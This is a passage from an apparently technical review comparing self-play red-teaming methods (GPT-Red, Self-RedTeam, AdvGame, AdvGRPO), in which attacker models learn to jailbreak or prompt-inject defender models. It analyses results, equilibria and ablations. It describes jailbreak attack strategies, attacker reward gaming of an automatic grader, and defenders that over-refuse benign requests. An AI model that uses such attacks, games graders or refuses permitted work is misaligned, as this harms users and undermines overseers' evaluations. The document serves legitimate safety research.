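Wallace and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which the attacker tried to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. The attack success rate dipped repeatedly, which they report happened when the defender learned to resist the current strategy. The attacker then switched to another. Simple attacks appeared early, and some stronger, more complex ones appeared only later.

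Two other results point to an arms race, although the repeated dips would also fit a cycle. The defender's resistance on held-out tests rose almost steadily, and faster and further than when it trained against frozen attackers. In the researchers' checkpoint table, later attackers were also stronger against nearly all the saved defenders. In the invented cycle, by contrast, attacker 3 does worse than attacker 1 against two of the three defenders.

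The description of the table gives more information about the attackers than about the defenders. A late defender could still have become weaker against an early attacker, as long as later attackers beat it even more often. The steady held-out gains make a large relapse unlikely, though. These attackers can also test drafts before submitting one, so the later ones may simply have become better at searching for a weakness.

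OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a held-out prompt-injection exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on that model succeeded. After one grading error was corrected, GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a stored set that people had written for a 2025 competition, which is direct evidence that these old weaknesses hadn't returned. On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, its success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

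GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the 4% figure belongs above the diagonal of a checkpoint table, where older attackers are tested against newer defenders. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do much better.

All of this evidence comes from one developer reporting on its own models. Most of it is in plots without the underlying numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the gains were or how many cases fall outside "nearly all".

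### Three smaller loops

Three research teams have published loops for smaller models, mostly aimed at jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request. The loops are Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues), and AdvGRPO, from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
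| Weights | One model plays both roles | Separate models | Separate models |
| Zero-sum? | The core reward is, but added terms are not | No | The attack score is, but other rewards are not |
| Source of reward | A classifier labels harm and refusals | A judge picks the better of two outputs | A judge scores several qualities from 0 to 1 |
| Updates | Both roles at every step | Both models at every step | Ten steps for one model, then ten for the other |
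| Main stabilisers | KL penalty; separate scaling of each role's rewards | KL penalty; outputs sampled from averaged weights | KL penalty; separate scaling of each reward; an attacker trained in advance |

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. They also argue that the two objectives can interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues found that one model could learn both roles if they scaled the rewards for each role separately. Sharing weights also takes less memory.

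No experiment isolates the effect of shared weights or of the zero-sum reward. The nearest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO, which makes it more like Self-RedTeam. Attacks on this version succeeded 22% of the time on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, compared with 41% for Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rates were 15% and 17%. But this version has both separate weights and a reward that isn't zero-sum, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

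Comparisons across papers are weaker still. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their WildJailbreak results of 21% to 32% with 8.5% for AdvGame and 41% for Self-RedTeam, but they took the last two figures from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B, yet the untrained model scored 86% in one evaluation and 70% in the other, so the results aren't on the same scale.

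The training curves mostly settle. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined and almost 100% of the defender's answers became harmless. AdvGRPO's rewards fluctuated as the two models adapted, then converged after about 500 steps. AdvGame's main version was stable, but the GRPO version fluctuated widely, and the defender in that version got worse later in training.

A plateau doesn't prove that training has reached an equilibrium, though, because a falling learning rate could flatten the curves even if the players could still improve. AdvGRPO's co-training lasted at most 500 steps, under a schedule that normally brings the learning rate close to zero by the end. Self-RedTeam's learning rate had fallen to about a third of its starting value when training stopped at step 200.

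A settled loop also doesn't imply a robust defender. After Self-RedTeam training, the five models that Liu and colleagues tested still gave harmful answers to 21% to 54% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, depending on the model. None of the three papers reports a table of attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints, so small cycles could have gone unnoticed.

### What Self-RedTeam's theorem promises

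Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game. The reward model scores an unsafe answer −1 and a safe answer at least 0, and a plain refusal counts as safe.

At equilibrium, the defender doesn't give an unsafe answer to any prompt. If it did, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must hold the defender's average score to −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

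The theorem covers even prompts that never came up in training. But it describes an end point, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee training will reach that point. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't protect against that model's errors.

The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. For a defender that samples, the proof shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that scored 1 on 60% of its answers to a prompt and −1 on the other 40% would meet this condition, with an average of 0.2.

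The theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the defender is useless. If the attacker only sends a request to which no answer scores better than a refusal, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy for the defender.

Liu and colleagues restate the game with constraints to connect the theorem to their actual training, including one that forbids the defender from refusing benign requests. They say the theorem still applies unchanged, but its proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which this constraint rules out. The proof would work with a defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers benign ones, but only if it could always tell the two apart, which the attacker tries to make difficult.

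Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame, with KL penalties on both players, has exactly one equilibrium if each model can choose its outputs separately for every prompt and the defender knows the original request behind each prompt. Real networks meet neither condition, and having a single equilibrium doesn't ensure that training reaches it.

### Over-refusal as overshoot

A defender can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, but it may overshoot, becoming more cautious than the task requires and refusing harmless requests too.

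Self-RedTeam's reward for refusals shows how caution could swing back and forth. Measured in units of the reward's size, the defender scores 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and −1 otherwise. Take a group of requests that look alike to the defender. If a share q of them are harmful and the defender refuses with probability p, its average score is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Substituting x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 turns this into L = xy, the game in which the players circle forever. When most of these requests are harmful, the defender learns to refuse them. The attacker then scores higher by making benign requests look harmful, until the defender starts answering again and harmful requests succeed again.

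Including benign tasks limits this motion. Half of Self-RedTeam's starting requests are harmful and half are benign, and the attacker loses reward if its rewrite turns one kind into the other. The attacker can still choose how to disguise each request, but it no longer benefits from flooding the defender with one kind. AdvGRPO also gives the defender equal numbers of harmful and benign tasks, and the defender's helpfulness on benign tasks stayed high throughout training. None of these papers reports the kind of refusal cycle that the formula suggests.

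Over-refusal can remain at the end of training. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama model with AdvGame, the share of benign WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 99% to 70%. For Qwen, the share fell only from 100% to 94%. They suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write benign requests that looked harmful, so the defender got little training in answering them.

The GRPO version of AdvGame shows why attack success should be measured alongside helpfulness. On Llama, it reduced attack success to below 2% on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild. These rates were lower than the main version's, but the model answered only 46% of WildJailbreak's benign requests.

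Private reasoning may help a model tell harmful requests from benign ones. In Self-RedTeam, each role can think before it writes, and its opponent doesn't see those thoughts. A Llama model answered 53% of WildJailbreak's benign requests without private reasoning and 94% with the full method. The full method also added fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, which could account for part of the gain.

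### What the ablations found

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the resulting attack success rates in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
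| Outputs come from the current weights, without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker mattered least. It halved attack success on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judge and the averaging had much larger effects, so the quality of the training signal may matter more than how fast the attacker adapts.

Both models learn from attacks and answers generated with the averaged weights. Averaging smooths out recent changes, which may keep each model from adjusting too sharply to the other's latest update. It is unclear how much smoothing took place. The paper calls its setting of 0.95 a decay rate, which usually means keeping 95% of the old average, but the printed formula gives 95% of the weight to the current model.

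Averaging weights doesn't always help either. When Paulus and colleagues used averaged weights to generate outputs for the GRPO version of AdvGame, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 56%. GRPO seems to depend more on learning from the current model's own outputs, whereas AdvGame's usual training method, a form of DPO, can learn from another model's outputs.

Self-RedTeam's ablations are stronger evidence for using an adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either against fixed attacks or by self-play. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 51% after training against fixed attacks and 27% after self-play.

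But self-play also lowered the model's win rate on a test of ordinary instructions from 37% to 21%. Mixing in examples of the original model's own answers restored the win rate to 38%, but attack success rose to 37%. The model trained on fixed attacks had an attack success rate of about 51% with the same examples mixed in.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their ablations with three random seeds. WildJailbreak attack success averaged 22% for the full recipe, 30% without separate scaling of the rewards and 32% without an attacker trained in advance. Those gaps are only about as large as their standard errors, because some seeds did far worse than others. The runs also stopped after 300 steps, and the main run took longer than that to converge.

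Training the attacker first may help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. The defender then sees too few successful attacks to learn from.

The length of each player's turn made little difference. When the models switched turns after every step instead of every ten, attack success on WildJailbreak was 23%. Other schedules give one side more updates. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker trains twice before each defender update, and the defender updates only if there are enough successful examples.

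### When the attacker runs out of ideas

A loop can also look stable because the attacker keeps repeating the same few kinds of attack, which resembles mode collapse in GANs. The defender may then learn to resist only those kinds.

Training an attacker against a fixed defender encourages it to rely on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The attacker trained alone also became less faithful to the original requests, preserving their intent only about 60% of the time.

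Other experiments suggest that a changing defender isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues report that early self-play runs with one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. The attacks in AdvGRPO also became less varied. Self-RedTeam's runs lasted only 200 steps, so its attacker may have had less time to collapse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's word choices more random. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The other had little effect on either. Under both, the attacker still relied on rewording a few familiar framings. These tests used a fixed defender, so they don't show whether the remedies would work better when the defender is also being trained.

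The defender's weaknesses are consistent with training on a narrow range of attacks. AdvGame cut the attack success rate against the Llama model from 59% to 6% on WildJailbreak but only from 49% to 42% on DAN. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited AdvGame's attacker to readable text. On Qwen, two methods that write readable attacks succeeded against AdvGame's defender 7% and 10% of the time, while a method that searches for unreadable strings succeeded 25% of the time, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam's defender.

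GPT-Red trains against a varied group of defenders, some of which strongly resist different kinds of attack. One attack is therefore less likely to work on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each model's particular weakness. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded on one model often failed on the others. That fits this explanation, but the evidence that using several defenders prevents collapse comes from preliminary runs without published numbers.

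**Replay of old attacks.** In the invented cycle, a developer could train the next defender against all three saved attackers. On average, their attacks succeed 50% of the time against each existing defender, so training no longer favours a return to defender 1. Only a defender that resists several attackers at once would do better. This resembles fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past choices.

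If replayed attacks fill most of each batch, the defender is slow to respond to new ones, much as a long replay buffer delays a GAN's discriminator. A sensible mixture would probably include recent attacks in every batch and sample older ones less often.

An attacker can earn reward without finding a real weakness. In one example from GPT-Red's training, the defender had instructions to avoid emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training on such cases could teach the defender to refuse ordinary requests.

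Each system has its own checks. GPT-Red rejects attacks that a realistic outsider couldn't carry out. AdvGame never ranks an attack that changes the original request's meaning above one that keeps it. AdvGRPO gives the attacker no reward for prompt quality if it answers the harmful request itself, and gives the defender none if it switches to another script to confuse the judge.

### Which fixes have isolated tests

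Most of the parts these teams tested separately are details of the training method. There is much less evidence for the fixes aimed most directly at cycling and over-refusal.

| Fix | Isolated test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker that keeps learning | Yes, in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and GPT-Red | Usually a safer defender; almost no effect on HarmBench in AdvGame |
| Averaged weights | Yes, in AdvGame | Large benefit with DPO, large harm with GRPO |
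| Comparing two answers instead of scoring each | Yes, in AdvGame | Large benefit with DPO |
| Separate scaling of each reward | Yes, in AdvGRPO | Probably helpful, but results vary widely between seeds |
| Attacker trained in advance | Yes, in AdvGRPO | Probably helpful, but results vary widely between seeds |
| Many defenders | Only in preliminary GPT-Red runs | More varied attacks, without published numbers |
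| Benign tasks | No | All four systems require the defender to remain useful |
| Validity checks | No | All four systems use some form of them |
| Replay of old attacks | No | Unknown |

Nobody has removed the benign tasks or validity checks, understandably, because without benign tasks the defender would probably refuse everything, and without validity checks the attacker would probably cheat. The effect of replay is harder to predict. Two runs that differ only in whether they use replay would test it directly, if each included a checkpoint table. The tables should be compared on early attackers against late defenders, where a returning weakness would show up first.
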